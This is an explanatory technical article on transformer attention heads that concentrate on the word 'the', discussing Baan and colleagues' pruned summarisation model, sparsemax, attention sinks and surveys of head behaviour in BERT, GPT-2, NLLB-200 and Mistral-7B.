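# Attention heads that fix on words such as "the": what they do and why pruning can leave them in place

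## How an attention head works and how it can fix on one word

An attention head is a small unit of a transformer, the neural-network design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. For each word of a text, a head takes a weighted average of information from the words around it, and researchers often describe a head by the kind of word that gets most of the weight. In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) found a head in a news-summarising model that put almost all its weight on the word "the". They could see no use for this in summarising, yet the head remained after pruning removed most of the heads around it.

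"The" is a function word, a frequent grammatical word with little meaning of its own, like "of" or "and". Function words form a closed class, so a language rarely gains new ones, and they tend to stand at the edges of phrases. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (Yang, Getz and Wilcox, 2026) lists these traits and adds that the line between function words and content words such as "dog" is not always sharp. Despite having little meaning, "the" still carries information. English determiners (articles and words such as "this") occur only at the beginning of noun phrases, so a reader who sees "the" can expect a noun soon.

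A head that fixes on a word such as "the" may be idle. It may also supply a constant quantity that the rest of the model depends on, or pick up information that earlier layers have stored at that word. We need a little arithmetic to tell these possibilities apart.

### What a head computes

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The first transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), used vectors of 512 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. Each layer adds what it computes for a token to that token's vector. This running sum is the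 token's representation, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream.

A head multiplies the representation $x_i$ of each token $i$ by three learned matrices. The results are a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value vector $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query of one token and the key of another together determine the attention weight, the share of the head's attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$:

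$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, 64 in the original model. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and very large scores leave almost no gradient for training to follow. The formula as a whole is the softmax function. The value vector $v_j$ is the information that the head would take from token $j$ if it attended to it, and the head output is the weighted sum of these vectors, multiplied by one more learned matrix:

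$$o_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The model adds $o_i$ to the representation of token $i$. Vaswani and colleagues wrote this last step differently, joining the results of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplying the combined vector by a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two versions are equivalent, because the matrix can be split into one block per head, so that each head adds its own contribution independently of the others in its layer. Researchers can therefore ask what a single head does, and can switch one off while leaving the others running.

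The verbs usually used to describe attention are shorthand for these formulas. A token "attends to" or "looks at" another when the weight between them is large. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a head "reads" from the representations at some positions and "writes" to the one at the current position.

The softmax produces attention weights that are positive and sum to one, as Vig and Belinkov (2019) point out in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*. This matters a great deal for heads that fix on "the", because a head must put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the text suits its function. The weight often goes to an attention sink, a token that receives much attention although it has little relevance to the tokens attending to it.

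Which tokens a head can attend to depends on where the head is in the model. The original transformer has an encoder, which processes the source text, and a decoder, which generates the output one token at a time. In the encoder's self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the source text, and every token can attend to any other, before or after it. Some decoder heads attend to the output so far. Others take their queries from the decoder and their keys and values from the encoder's final representations, which lets a summariser use the article while it generates the summary. The head in the 2019 study was in the encoder, so the tokens attending to "the" were those of the article.

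Many studies of attention use models that have only an encoder, such as BERT, or only a decoder, such as GPT-2. In GPT-2, a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so a head cannot attend to "the" until the first "the" has appeared. Before that, its weight has to fall on other tokens.

### One sentence with numbers

This example follows an encoder head as it computes its output for "door" in the sentence "She closed the door". The table gives invented scores (dot products divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$) and invented value vectors with two entries each.

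| Token | Score | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0.01 | (4, 0) | (0.04, 0.00) |
| closed | 0 | 0.01 | (−2, 3) | (−0.02, 0.03) |
| the | 4.56 | 0.96 | (1, −1) | (0.96, −0.96) |
| door | 0.69 | 0.02 | (3, 2) | (0.06, 0.04) |
| Sum | | 1.00 | | (1.04, −0.89) |

The exponentials of the four scores are about 1, 1, 96 and 2, and dividing each by their sum gives the weights. The weighted sum of the value vectors, (1.04, −0.89), is close to the value vector of "the", although the other three tokens have longer value vectors. Multiplying this sum by $W_O$ then gives nearly the output that "the" would have produced alone.

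Now suppose that "She", "closed" and "the" itself spread their weight in the same way. The head then adds nearly the same vector to all four tokens. A head is fixed on a word when it puts almost all its weight on occurrences of that word, whatever token is attending.

How much the head adds depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. If the value vector of "the" were (0.01, −0.01) and everything else stayed the same, the sum would shrink to about (0.09, 0.06), less than a tenth of its former length, and most of what remained would come from the other three tokens. A plot of the attention weights would look the same. A head that adds almost nothing to a token's representation in this way performs a no-op.

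For a head to fix on "the", the key of "the" has to score well against every query, including those of verbs and prepositions. This is easy if the queries share a common part. Write each query as $q_i = c + r_i$, where $c$ is the same for all tokens. The score of "the" then contains the term $c \cdot k_{\text{the}}$, which does not depend on the attending token and outweighs the rest if it is large enough. There is some reason to expect a common part, because Ethayarajh (2019) found in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* that the representations of all words in BERT and GPT-2 point in broadly similar directions. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Ethayarajh did not study attention heads, so this is only a plausible explanation of how a head comes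 to fix on "the".

A modest lead in score is also enough to give "the" most of the attention weight, because the softmax exponentiates the scores. In an article of 400 tokens, 20 of them "the", a lead of about 6.1 over every other token gives the 20 occurrences a combined 0.96 of the weight.

### Different occurrences of "the"

When "the" occurs several times in a text, a head fixed on it returns a mixture of the value vectors from those occurrences. At the input to the first layer, the occurrences differ only in their position codes. From the second layer on, they also differ in the information the first layer has mixed in from surrounding tokens.

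Ethayarajh measured how much a word's representation changes with context by taking the average cosine similarity between its representations in different sentences, corrected for the similarity that any two words show. The similarity fell in higher layers of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model that is not a transformer. "The", "of" and "to" were among the words whose representations varied most. This is slightly surprising for words with so few senses, and Ethayarajh attributes it to the variety of contexts in which they appear. On average, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's representations.

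Beyond the first layer, "the value vector of 'the'" is a simplification. A head in a later layer could attend only to "the" and still pass on information about the sentence containing that "the". Whether it does depends on $W_V$, which in the original transformer reduces 512 numbers to 64 and may discard the differences that Ethayarajh measured.

### A noun's own article and any "the"

A head can also attend heavily to "the" because it tracks ordinary grammar. In "the dog chased a cat near the river", a head that links nouns to their articles would have "dog" attend to the first "the", "cat" to "a", and "river" to the second "the". A head fixed on "the" would have all three nouns, as well as "chased" and "near", attend to one "the" or the other. We can tell the two heads apart by looking at where words without an article attend, and which article each noun attends to when there are several.

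The direction of attention also matters. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a simple classifier that, given a word, picks the other word it attends to most. One head in layer 8 linked determiners to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for always guessing the next word. In that head, "the" attends to a noun such as "door", whereas in a head fixed on "the", other words attend to "the".

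Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, tested how well single heads find a determiner's noun and a noun's determiner. The best head for finding the noun was right 95.2% of the time. The best head for finding the determiner was right 62.3% of the time, only slightly above the 56.5% they got by always choosing the most common relative position. These results are good evidence that BERT has heads that find the noun belonging to an article, but only weak evidence that it has single heads that find the article belonging to a noun.

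In GPT-2, tokens can't attend to later tokens, so a noun can attend to the article before it but not the reverse. Vig and Belinkov calculated what share of each GPT-2 head's attention lands on determiners, and the five heads with the largest shares were all in the first four of the model's twelve layers. Their measure adds up attention from every token, so a high share could come from nouns attending to their own articles, from fixation, or from both.

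### Where the head looks, what it writes and whether the model uses it

The attention weights of such a head show where it looks, but not what it writes or whether the model uses what it writes. What it writes also depends on the value vectors and the output matrix. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of tokens to read from is completely separable from what the head reads there and how it writes it. In the invented sentence above, changing one value vector altered the output more than tenfold without changing the attention weights.

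Research has concentrated on where heads look, largely because this is easy to see. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, calls the attention pattern the readable "where" of a head and the value path its opaque "what". Oskin prompted a conventional model with "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model continued with "worst", and translated each component's contribution into the vocabulary words it promoted. Some feed-forward units clearly favoured superlatives or negative words. The attention heads promoted incoherent tokens, and "worst" ranked beyond 44,000. A head's output may therefore be far from zero even when it can't be read as words, so it is risky to conclude from an unintelligible output that the head does nothing.

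A head could write a long vector that no later layer uses, or a short one that a later layer depends on. Each head works in a small part of the representation, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues note that heads can write to entirely separate parts and never interact. Even a vector that is the same for every token may be useful, because later layers can come to rely on it much as they would on a constant built into the model.

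Researchers test whether a model uses a head's output by ablating or pruning the head. To ablate part of a trained model is to switch it off and see what changes. For a head, this means replacing its output with zero (zero ablation) or with its average (mean ablation). Pruning removes heads permanently. In most of the work on this problem, researchers prune by training a gate on each head, with a penalty for every gate that stays open.

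## The summarisation model whose surviving head looked only at "the"

Baan and colleagues wanted to know whether attention can show people what a summarising model is doing. They began with heads that looked promising, such as one that picked out place names. They came across the head fixed on "the" near the end of the study, after they had replaced the model's softmax with a function that can set attention weights to exactly zero and pruned two thirds of the heads they were studying.

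### The model and its three scores

Baan and colleagues used a CopyTransformer, a transformer summariser in which one decoder head learns to copy words from the article. The encoder and decoder each have four layers, with eight heads per layer. They trained the model on 287,226 pairs from CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles with short summaries. The articles average 781 tokens and the summaries 56, and they cut each article to 400 words.

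They analysed 64 heads, the 32 in the encoder and the 32 in the decoder that attend to the article. They left out the decoder heads that attend to the summary so far, partly because the text available to those heads grows with every generated word, which makes the counting much harder.

Each head received three scores, computed on 1,000 articles. The relative-position score is the share of steps at which the head's largest weight falls on a neighbouring token. The named-entity share is the fraction of the head's attention that goes to names, such as those of people, places and organisations. POS-KL measures how much the head's distribution of attention across parts of speech differs from their frequencies in the text.

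Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, had introduced POS-KL a few months earlier. A tagger first labels every word of an article with one of 12 parts of speech, and counting the labels gives the share $p_t$ of each part of speech $t$ in the text. Adding up the attention that each part of speech receives gives a second set of shares, $a_t$. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, averaged over all the articles:

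$$\text{POS-KL} = \sum_t a_t \ln \frac{a_t}{p_t}$$

The divergence is not symmetric, and neither paper gives its direction. The formula above takes the divergence of the attention from the text, which stays finite when a head gives some part of speech no attention. The divergence of the text from the attention would be infinite in that case.

Suppose that determiners make up 10% of the words in an article. A head puts 95% of its weight on them and spreads the other 5% over the remaining words in proportion to their frequency. Its score is

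$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.10} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.90} \approx 2.14 - 0.14 = 2.0$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If another head does the same with nouns, which make up 30% of the words, it scores only about 1.0:

$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.30} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.70} \approx 1.10 - 0.13 = 0.97$$

With the divergence reversed, the scores would be about 2.4 and 1.5, so the determiner head comes out ahead either way.

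Both heads put the same share of their weight on one part of speech, but the determiner head scores twice as high because determiners are rarer. Even a head with all its weight on nouns could score only $\ln(1/0.30)$, or about 1.2. A head therefore gets a higher POS-KL score when it focuses narrowly, especially on an uncommon part of speech. The formula doesn't take the summary into account, so a head can score very highly without contributing anything useful to it.

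POS-KL also can't distinguish "the" from "a" or "this", since all three are determiners. It adds up attention from every token, so it doesn't show which token attended to which. Baan and colleagues had to inspect the head itself to find out that it attended to "the".

### Ablation and pruning in the ordinary model

The ordinary model, with softmax attention, showed nothing like a head fixed on "the". In their earlier paper, Baan and colleagues list POS-KL for all 32 decoder heads in each of two models that differ only in their random starting values. The highest score was 0.42, for a head with 43% of its attention on punctuation. Nouns drew the largest share of attention in 58 of the 64 heads. Only one head attended most to a class of function words, prepositions, which received just 24% of its attention. In the encoder, where the "the" head later appeared, they found no specialisation in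 parts of speech, and most heads seemed to track relative position.

Baan and colleagues ablated the heads of the ordinary model one at a time and measured the effect with ROUGE, which compares a generated summary with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both summaries in the same order. On 1,000 summaries, ablating the copy head changed ROUGE-1 significantly, but ablating any other single head did not, including the "location" head, which picked out place names.

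I would not read too much into this, because a head could change many summaries, improving some and worsening others, without changing the average score. The two models with different starting values had almost the same average ROUGE-1, 38.76 and 38.81, yet their scores on individual articles differed by eight points on average.

Pruning with penalised gates then removed 34 of the 64 heads, and ROUGE-1 fell only from 38.76 to 38.67. A milder penalty removed two heads and raised the score to 39.12, so small changes to the model can shift the score by much more than that 0.09-point drop.

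Pruning removed 34 heads, including the location head. All the relative-position heads stayed, making up almost half of the 30 survivors. Baan and colleagues then ablated the survivors one at a time. Six of these ablations now caused a significant drop in ROUGE, and most of the six heads involved were strong relative-position heads. What a head attended to was already a poor guide to whether it would survive pruning, since the location head had looked useful for summarising news and the relative-position heads merely attended to the next or previous word.

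### How sparsemax can make a mild preference total

Even the specialised heads of the ordinary model put considerable weight on unrelated tokens. Baan and colleagues blamed the softmax, which never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, and replaced it with sparsemax. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, had proposed this function as an alternative that can ignore tokens completely. It takes the scores $z$ and returns the closest set of weights $p$ that are non-negative and sum to one:

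$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \underset{p}{\arg\min}\, \lVert p - z \rVert^2$$

The solution is simple to compute. Every score is reduced by the same threshold $\tau$, anything below zero becomes zero, and $\tau$ is whatever number makes the results sum to one:

$$p_j = \max(0,\; z_j - \tau)$$

If three tokens have scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.3, softmax gives them weights of about 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13. If sparsemax gives weight only to the top token, then $2.0 - \tau = 1$, so $\tau = 1$. The other two scores are below 1, so the assumption holds and the weights are 1, 0 and 0. If the second score were 1.5, the top two tokens would share the weight, so $(2.0 - \tau) + (1.5 - \tau) = 1$, which gives $\tau = 1.25$ and weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

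Martins and Astudillo prove that a single token gets all the weight exactly when its score is at least 1 higher than every other score. A word that occurs many times needs a much smaller lead. "The" gets all the weight once the leads of its occurrences over the highest-scoring other token add up to 1, because the threshold has then risen to that other token's score.

In the earlier example of 400 tokens, 20 of them "the", the softmax needed a lead of about 6.1 to give "the" most of the weight. With sparsemax, a lead of 0.05 for each occurrence is enough to give it all the weight. The softmax would turn the same lead into 5.2% of the weight, barely more than the 5% share of "the" in the text. Sparsemax needs a smaller lead when the word is more frequent.

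Such a preference may also be hard to undo in training. In the gradient that Martins and Astudillo derive, tokens with zero weight drop out. Once all of a token's attention goes to "the", slightly raising any other token's score does not change the attention weights, so that step gives no training signal to raise the score. The gradient can then only shift weight between occurrences of "the". This follows from the formulas, but Baan and colleagues do not report scores for their head, so it is unclear whether the head became fixed in this way.

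Some evidence suggests that sparsemax does not suit every head. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, trained translation models in which each head learned its own degree of sparsity, anywhere between softmax and sparsemax. Most of the heads whose training they plotted first moved towards softmax, and some became sparse only after about a thousand steps. By the end of training, the encoder heads had split into a very sparse group and a dense one. Correia and colleagues suggest that entirely sparse transformers may be suboptimal. Baan and colleagues built on this work but used the sparsest setting for every head they converted, so a head that would have done better with dense attention could not learn it.

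### The sparse model before and after pruning

Sparsemax worked well in nearly all of the model. In the encoder, it set 97% of attention weights to zero without hurting the summaries, so each token attended to about 12 of the 400 tokens on average. In the copy head, however, it roughly halved ROUGE. Baan and colleagues therefore kept softmax in the top decoder layer and used sparsemax everywhere else. The table compares this model with the ordinary one.

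| Model | Heads pruned (encoder + decoder) | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0 | 38.76 | 17.13 | 36.00 |
| Softmax, pruned | 34 (20 + 14) | 38.67 | 16.66 | 36.06 |
| Sparsemax below the top decoder layer | 0 | 38.51 | 16.87 | 35.66 |
| Sparsemax below the top decoder layer, pruned | 43 (22 + 21) | 38.45 | 16.63 | 35.39 |

Before pruning, the sparse model looked clearly better than the ordinary one. Its heads scored higher on POS-KL and on named entities, and nine of them changed ROUGE significantly when ablated, whereas only the copy head did in the ordinary model. About three of the 64 tests would be significant by chance at a 5% threshold. Among the encoder heads with the highest POS-KL, Baan and colleagues noticed a strong focus on determiners or pronouns, which the ordinary model had not shown.

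Pruning removed 43 of the 64 heads, nine more than before, and ROUGE-1 fell only from 38.51 to 38.45. If the heads had become both more specialised and more important, pruning should have removed fewer. All eight softmax heads in the top decoder layer survived, so the 43 all came from the 56 sparsemax heads. Only three sparsemax heads were left in the decoder. Baan and colleagues suggest that the freedom to spread attention widely may be important, or that the top layer happened to matter more.

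The encoder kept ten heads. Five focused strongly on relative position, and the rest had high POS-KL scores. The strongest of these "syntactic" heads attended almost exclusively to "the". Baan and colleagues write that this does not appear to be a relevant specialisation for summarising.

The head scores high on POS-KL because it puts nearly all its weight on one determiner. It is puzzling, though, that the head survived a pruning procedure that removed more than two thirds of the encoder's heads.

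### What the paper leaves open about this head

The paper describes the head as attending "almost exclusively" to "the" but doesn't give the exact share, which could matter. If the value vectors at "the" are very small, a head with 99.9% of its weight on "the" would add far less than one with 95%. The paper reports neither the value vectors nor the head's output, so we can't tell whether the head adds almost nothing or adds the same large vector to every token.

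It is also unclear which "the" each token attended to. If nearly all of the head's attention went to "the", then verbs and prepositions must have attended to it as well as nouns, so the head did more than link nouns to their own articles. Sparsemax allows each token to attend to the nearest "the", in which case the head could have passed on information about the surrounding phrase. It also allows all tokens to attend to the same few occurrences, in which case the head would have written nearly the same output at every position.

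Ablating this head in the pruned model would give the most direct evidence. Baan and colleagues plotted ablations for the surviving encoder heads but do not discuss the result for this one. A significant drop in ROUGE would show that the model had come to depend on the head, but the absence of a drop would be harder to interpret because an average score can hide changes in individual summaries.

Finally, there is only one such head. Baan and colleagues compared two sets of starting values for the ordinary model but not for the sparse one. The two ordinary models had similar numbers of relative-position heads, but only one had the location head. A second sparse model might therefore have no head fixed on "the", or several. Baan and colleagues also don't say whether the surviving head was the one that had focused on determiners or pronouns before pruning. Since the heads keep training while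 the gates close, pruning may have partly caused its fixation on "the".

So the claim that the head has no relevant specialisation is the authors' judgement, based on the word it attends to, and they did not test it. The judgement is reasonable, since it is hard to see how attending to "the" would help decide what belongs in a summary. But the location head had looked useful and proved dispensable, so this head could prove to be needed despite appearances.

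### Does sparse attention make heads easier to interpret?

The pruning results led Baan and colleagues to doubt whether sparsity makes attention more transparent. Other researchers have reached different conclusions, partly because they mean different things by interpretability. Some want to describe what a head does, and others want to know which words led the model to its output.

Sparsity seems to make heads somewhat easier to describe. Correia and colleagues found that the heads in their sparse translation models differed more from one another than those in a softmax model, with no loss in translation quality. One head grouped the pieces of words that the tokeniser had split. The best sparse head scored 89.8% for this behaviour, while no softmax head exceeded 80%. Other gains were slight. Heads that attend to the previous token gave it a median of 95.9% of their weight in the adaptive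 sparse model and 93.5% in the softmax model.

Correia and colleagues also found a head that, when the attending token was a question word, put 99.5% of its weight on the question mark at the end of the sentence in the adaptive model and 98.5% in the softmax model. So a softmax head can also concentrate almost completely on one token. When "what" appeared in a sentence that was not a question, the head no longer concentrated on the final token. Because its attention depended on the attending word and the kind of sentence, the head seems to have a purpose, which can't be inferred in the same way for a head that attends to "the" from every position.

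The evidence that sparse attention helps explain a model's output is less encouraging. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) trained small classifiers to judge the sentiment of reviews and the topic of newsgroup posts. They estimated each input word's importance from the gradient of the output and compared it with the attention the word received. In a two-layer transformer trained on IMDb film reviews, sparse attention from sparsemax matched word importance less closely than softmax attention did, with a rank correlation of 0.44 rather than 0.67. But sparse attention matched the importance of the model's internal representations more closely, with a correlation of 0.92 rather than 0.76.

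This can happen because the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words. Meister and colleagues measured how widely the influence on each internal vector was spread over the input, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). Their sparsemax transformers scored between 0.46 and 0.72. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes the vector at a position represents the word there, and call for tests of this assumption.

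Meister and colleagues' results vary, however. When they switched an LSTM, an older type of network, to sparsemax, the correlation with word importance rose from 0.25 to 0.45 on one of the three datasets. They also note that Treviso and Martins, using another measure in 2020, had found that sparsity made attention more useful for explaining decisions. The transformers Meister and colleagues studied had only one head per layer, so the study does not cover models with multiple heads per layer.

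*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) reports a more favourable result from tasks in which only one segment of the input determines the right answer. Sparsemax improved how often attention singled out that segment by more than 10%, while penalising spread-out attention during training did not help. This is compatible with the findings of Meister and colleagues if the attention here acts on segments that have not yet mixed with one another, so that a weight on a segment is a weight on that part of the input. This condition does not hold in the upper layers of a transformer.

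*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way to make attention sparse. The method starts with a trained language model and adds a gate to every link between two tokens in every head. Further training then closes as many gates as it can while keeping the model's prediction error near its original level. In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the links stayed open, and the error rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The open links keep their softmax weights, which are not rescaled to sum to one. A token can therefore attend to nothing in a given head, which sparsemax does not allow. With so few links open, this must be the usual case.

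The models also became easier to analyse. Draye and colleagues gave GPT-2 a string of letters to copy and counted the heads needed to account for 90% of its preference for the right letter. This took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across their tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. Draye and colleagues warn against treating such small circuits as complete explanations of what a model does. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also says that this kind of training makes attention patterns interpretable, and that its main limitation is the need to fine-tune an already trained model.

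Draye and colleagues do not discuss heads fixed on function words, but their method could be used to test why a head attends to "the". If it does so only because its attention weight has to go somewhere, nearly all of its links to "the" should close once it is free to attend to nothing. Some should stay open if the model needs what the head takes from "the". Open links would be clearer evidence than closed ones, because the training also closes useful links that other heads can replace.

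## Surveys of where attention heads look

Baan and colleagues found one head fixed on "the" in a small summariser. Researchers who recorded attention in larger models, over many more texts, have not reported another such head. They did find that heads often put most of their weight on a token with little meaning, usually a separator, a punctuation mark or the first token of the text.

### BERT and its separator token

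Clark and colleagues recorded the attention of BERT's 144 heads on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments, each with up to 128 tokens from two consecutive paragraphs. BERT's input begins with a classification token and has a separator token after each paragraph.

In layers 6 to 10, the two separator tokens got more than half of the heads' attention weight. They would have got about 1.6% if the heads had spread their weight evenly over all 128 tokens. Heads in the early layers tended to favour the classification token, and heads in the last layers favoured periods and commas.

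Clark and colleagues point out that the special tokens appear in every input, and that BERT's training task, guessing hidden words, never hides them. Periods and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the". If attention depended only on how common a token is, heads would attend to "the" more than to the comma. Clark and colleagues give no separate figure for "the", so it may draw some extra attention, but they describe no head that concentrates on it. In their determiner head, "the" attends to its noun.

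"What Does BERT Look At?" suggests that attending to the separator is a no-op for when a head's usual function does not apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs. It picks the right verb for 86.8% of direct objects, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word two places back. When the attending word is not a noun, the head puts most of its weight on the separator.

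To test the idea, Clark and colleagues calculated how strongly BERT's prediction error $L$ responds to each attention weight. From the formula for the head output, this response is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot W_O v_j$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the head's output at token $i$. For attention to the separators, the response becomes very small from layer 5 on, which is also where attention to them becomes high. Attending slightly more or slightly less to a separator therefore makes little difference to BERT's predictions.

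Under the formula, this could be because the vector $W_O v_j$ is short, so that the head adds almost nothing, or because it is long but points in a direction that hardly affects the error. The test covers only small changes in attention, so it can't show what would happen if the separator were removed.

Clark and colleagues considered another explanation, that separators gather a summary of the segment for other heads to read. Separators would then have to attend broadly to the text, but more than 90% of their attention goes to themselves and each other. This is a good argument against the explanation, although separators could still gather information in the first few layers if their attention is broader there.

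The evidence that BERT's separators are no-ops is little help in judging whether "the" would be one. The determiner head can carry information about "door" to the article in "the door", and a later head attending to that article could pick it up.

### Roles that researchers look for

A survey can also miss a head fixed on "the" because nobody looked for one. *The heads hypothesis* (2021), a study of BERT, lists the roles that earlier researchers had given to heads: attending to neighbouring tokens, grammatically related words, separators, tokens in the same sentence, rare words, pieces of the same word, or question marks. None of these roles involves function words, and the rare-word heads, which *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) describes in translation models, attend to uncommon words, unlike "the". Researchers usually score each head against a list of roles and apply a threshold,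 so a head with an unlisted role may get no label.

Vig and Belinkov came closer to searching directly for heads that fix on words such as "the" when they added up GPT-2's attention by part of speech. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head gave it more than twice the average share of attention. But they left out attention to the first token of each sentence, which made up 57% of the total and more than 97% in some heads. They called this "null attention" because it seemed to go there by default when no other token was relevant.

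Leaving out the first token can make a head look more specialised than it is. If a head puts 97% of its weight on the first token and 2% on determiners, determiners make up two thirds of what remains. This matters less for the five heads with the largest determiner shares, because they are in early layers, where heads put little weight on the first token.

### The first token of a text

The term "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), a paper about running language models on very long texts. A model normally keeps the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens in memory. Keeping only the most recent vectors saves memory, but this method fails as soon as those of the opening tokens are dropped.

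Xiao and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B predicted the text of a long book poorly when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, they found that heads in every layer after the first two attended heavily to the first token.

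They attribute this to the softmax, which has to place weight somewhere. In a model that attends only backwards, every later token can attend to the first token, so training can easily turn the first token into a sink.

The collapse also shows why a sink can still be needed when its gradient is small. If a head gives 96% of its weight to the sink and 4% to everything else, removing the sink makes each remaining weight 25 times as large, because the weights have to sum to one. The head then adds a large mixture of other tokens' value vectors, which it had almost ignored.

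Xiao and colleagues next replaced the four opening tokens with line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, nearly as good as before, and they concluded that position matters more than meaning. But a line break can itself be a sink, so it is not a neutral replacement. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) found that at layer 2 of the language model Mistral-7B, the vector for a text's first line break was 712 times as long as the median token's, while the vectors for later line breaks were of ordinary length. Replacing the opening tokens with content words would have been a stronger test.

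Xiao and colleagues also trained three small models, one of which could attend to nothing. They added 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so that the weights can sum to less than one:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{1 + \sum_l \exp(z_l)}$$

This model still needed the opening tokens. Its perplexity was 29,214 without them, 19.90 with one of them and 18.01 with four. It should not have needed them if sinks exist only because a head has to put its weight somewhere. The model may have depended on what its heads took from those tokens. Leaving weight unused may also have been difficult, because the added 1 acts like an extra token with a score of zero. To leave 96% of its weight unused among 1,024 tokens, a head would have to give all of them scores of around −10.

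### Why a test for sinks can miss "the"

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of attention sinks and counts BERT's separator tokens as sinks. In language models, the usual sink is the first token, but periods, line breaks and tokens with weak meaning can also be sinks. The last group may include function words, since some models have very large activations at "and" and "of".

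When a head is fixed on "the", the word seems to qualify as a sink, but a common test would not detect it. The test adds up the attention each token receives and flags tokens whose total is far above the average. One study that Su and colleagues cite set the threshold at 1,000 times the average.

In the earlier example of 400 tokens, the 20 occurrences of "the" received 96% of the weight. If they share it equally, each gets 19.2 times the average weight per token. Even if they received all the weight, each would get only 20 times the average. The attention is spread over too many occurrences for any one to stand out, so researchers would have to total it across all occurrences of each word to find such a head.

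### A translation model with a sink at the end

Sinks also appear in heads that a decoder uses to attend to the source text. Half of the heads that Baan and colleagues analysed are of this kind. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, studied such heads in NLLB-200, a model that translates between 200 languages. They used 1,000 English sentences with translations into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo.

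Special tokens received 78–87% of attention, almost all of which went to the end-of-sentence token. Punctuation received about 3% and language tags about 2%. The remaining tokens together received 9–17%. With German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, they received 17–20%.

Mutisya and Mugane conclude that these sinks depend on the token's identity, unlike the first-token sinks of language models, which depend on position. If they are right, a head fixed on "the" would resemble the sinks in NLLB-200 more than those in Llama. But the end marker is always the last token, so its identity and position never vary separately. The language tag also appears in every sentence but gets far less attention, a difference they attribute to the end marker's position. They did not move the marker or replace it with another token, so the results fit either explanation.

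Some of their figures also conflict. They write at one point that the language tag receives 40–45% of attention, but their breakdown by token type puts it at 1.5–2%.

Mutisya and Mugane call the remaining tokens "content tokens", but these include function words. "The" therefore shares the 9–17% with every other word in the sentence, so it can't be a major sink for this kind of attention overall. A single head fixed on "the" could still exist, because the model has 192 heads for this kind of attention, and one that gave all its weight to "the" would account for only about 0.5% of the total.

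### A census of Mistral-7B

Averages over a whole model can hide a single unusual head, so examining heads one by one is more useful. Oskin examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. The survey classifies attention by where it goes, excluding sinks, which it defines as the first 64 positions, line breaks and any token that receives more than 5% of the attention in a passage.

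| Where attention lands | Share of non-sink attention | Approximate share of all attention |
|---|---|---|
| Sinks | – | 60% |
| The attending token and the 64 before it | 52.5% | 21% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% | 7% |
| Function tokens at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% | 7% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token and their neighbours | 5.9% | 2% |
| Quotation marks, numbers, starts of sentences and similar | 5.8% | 2% |

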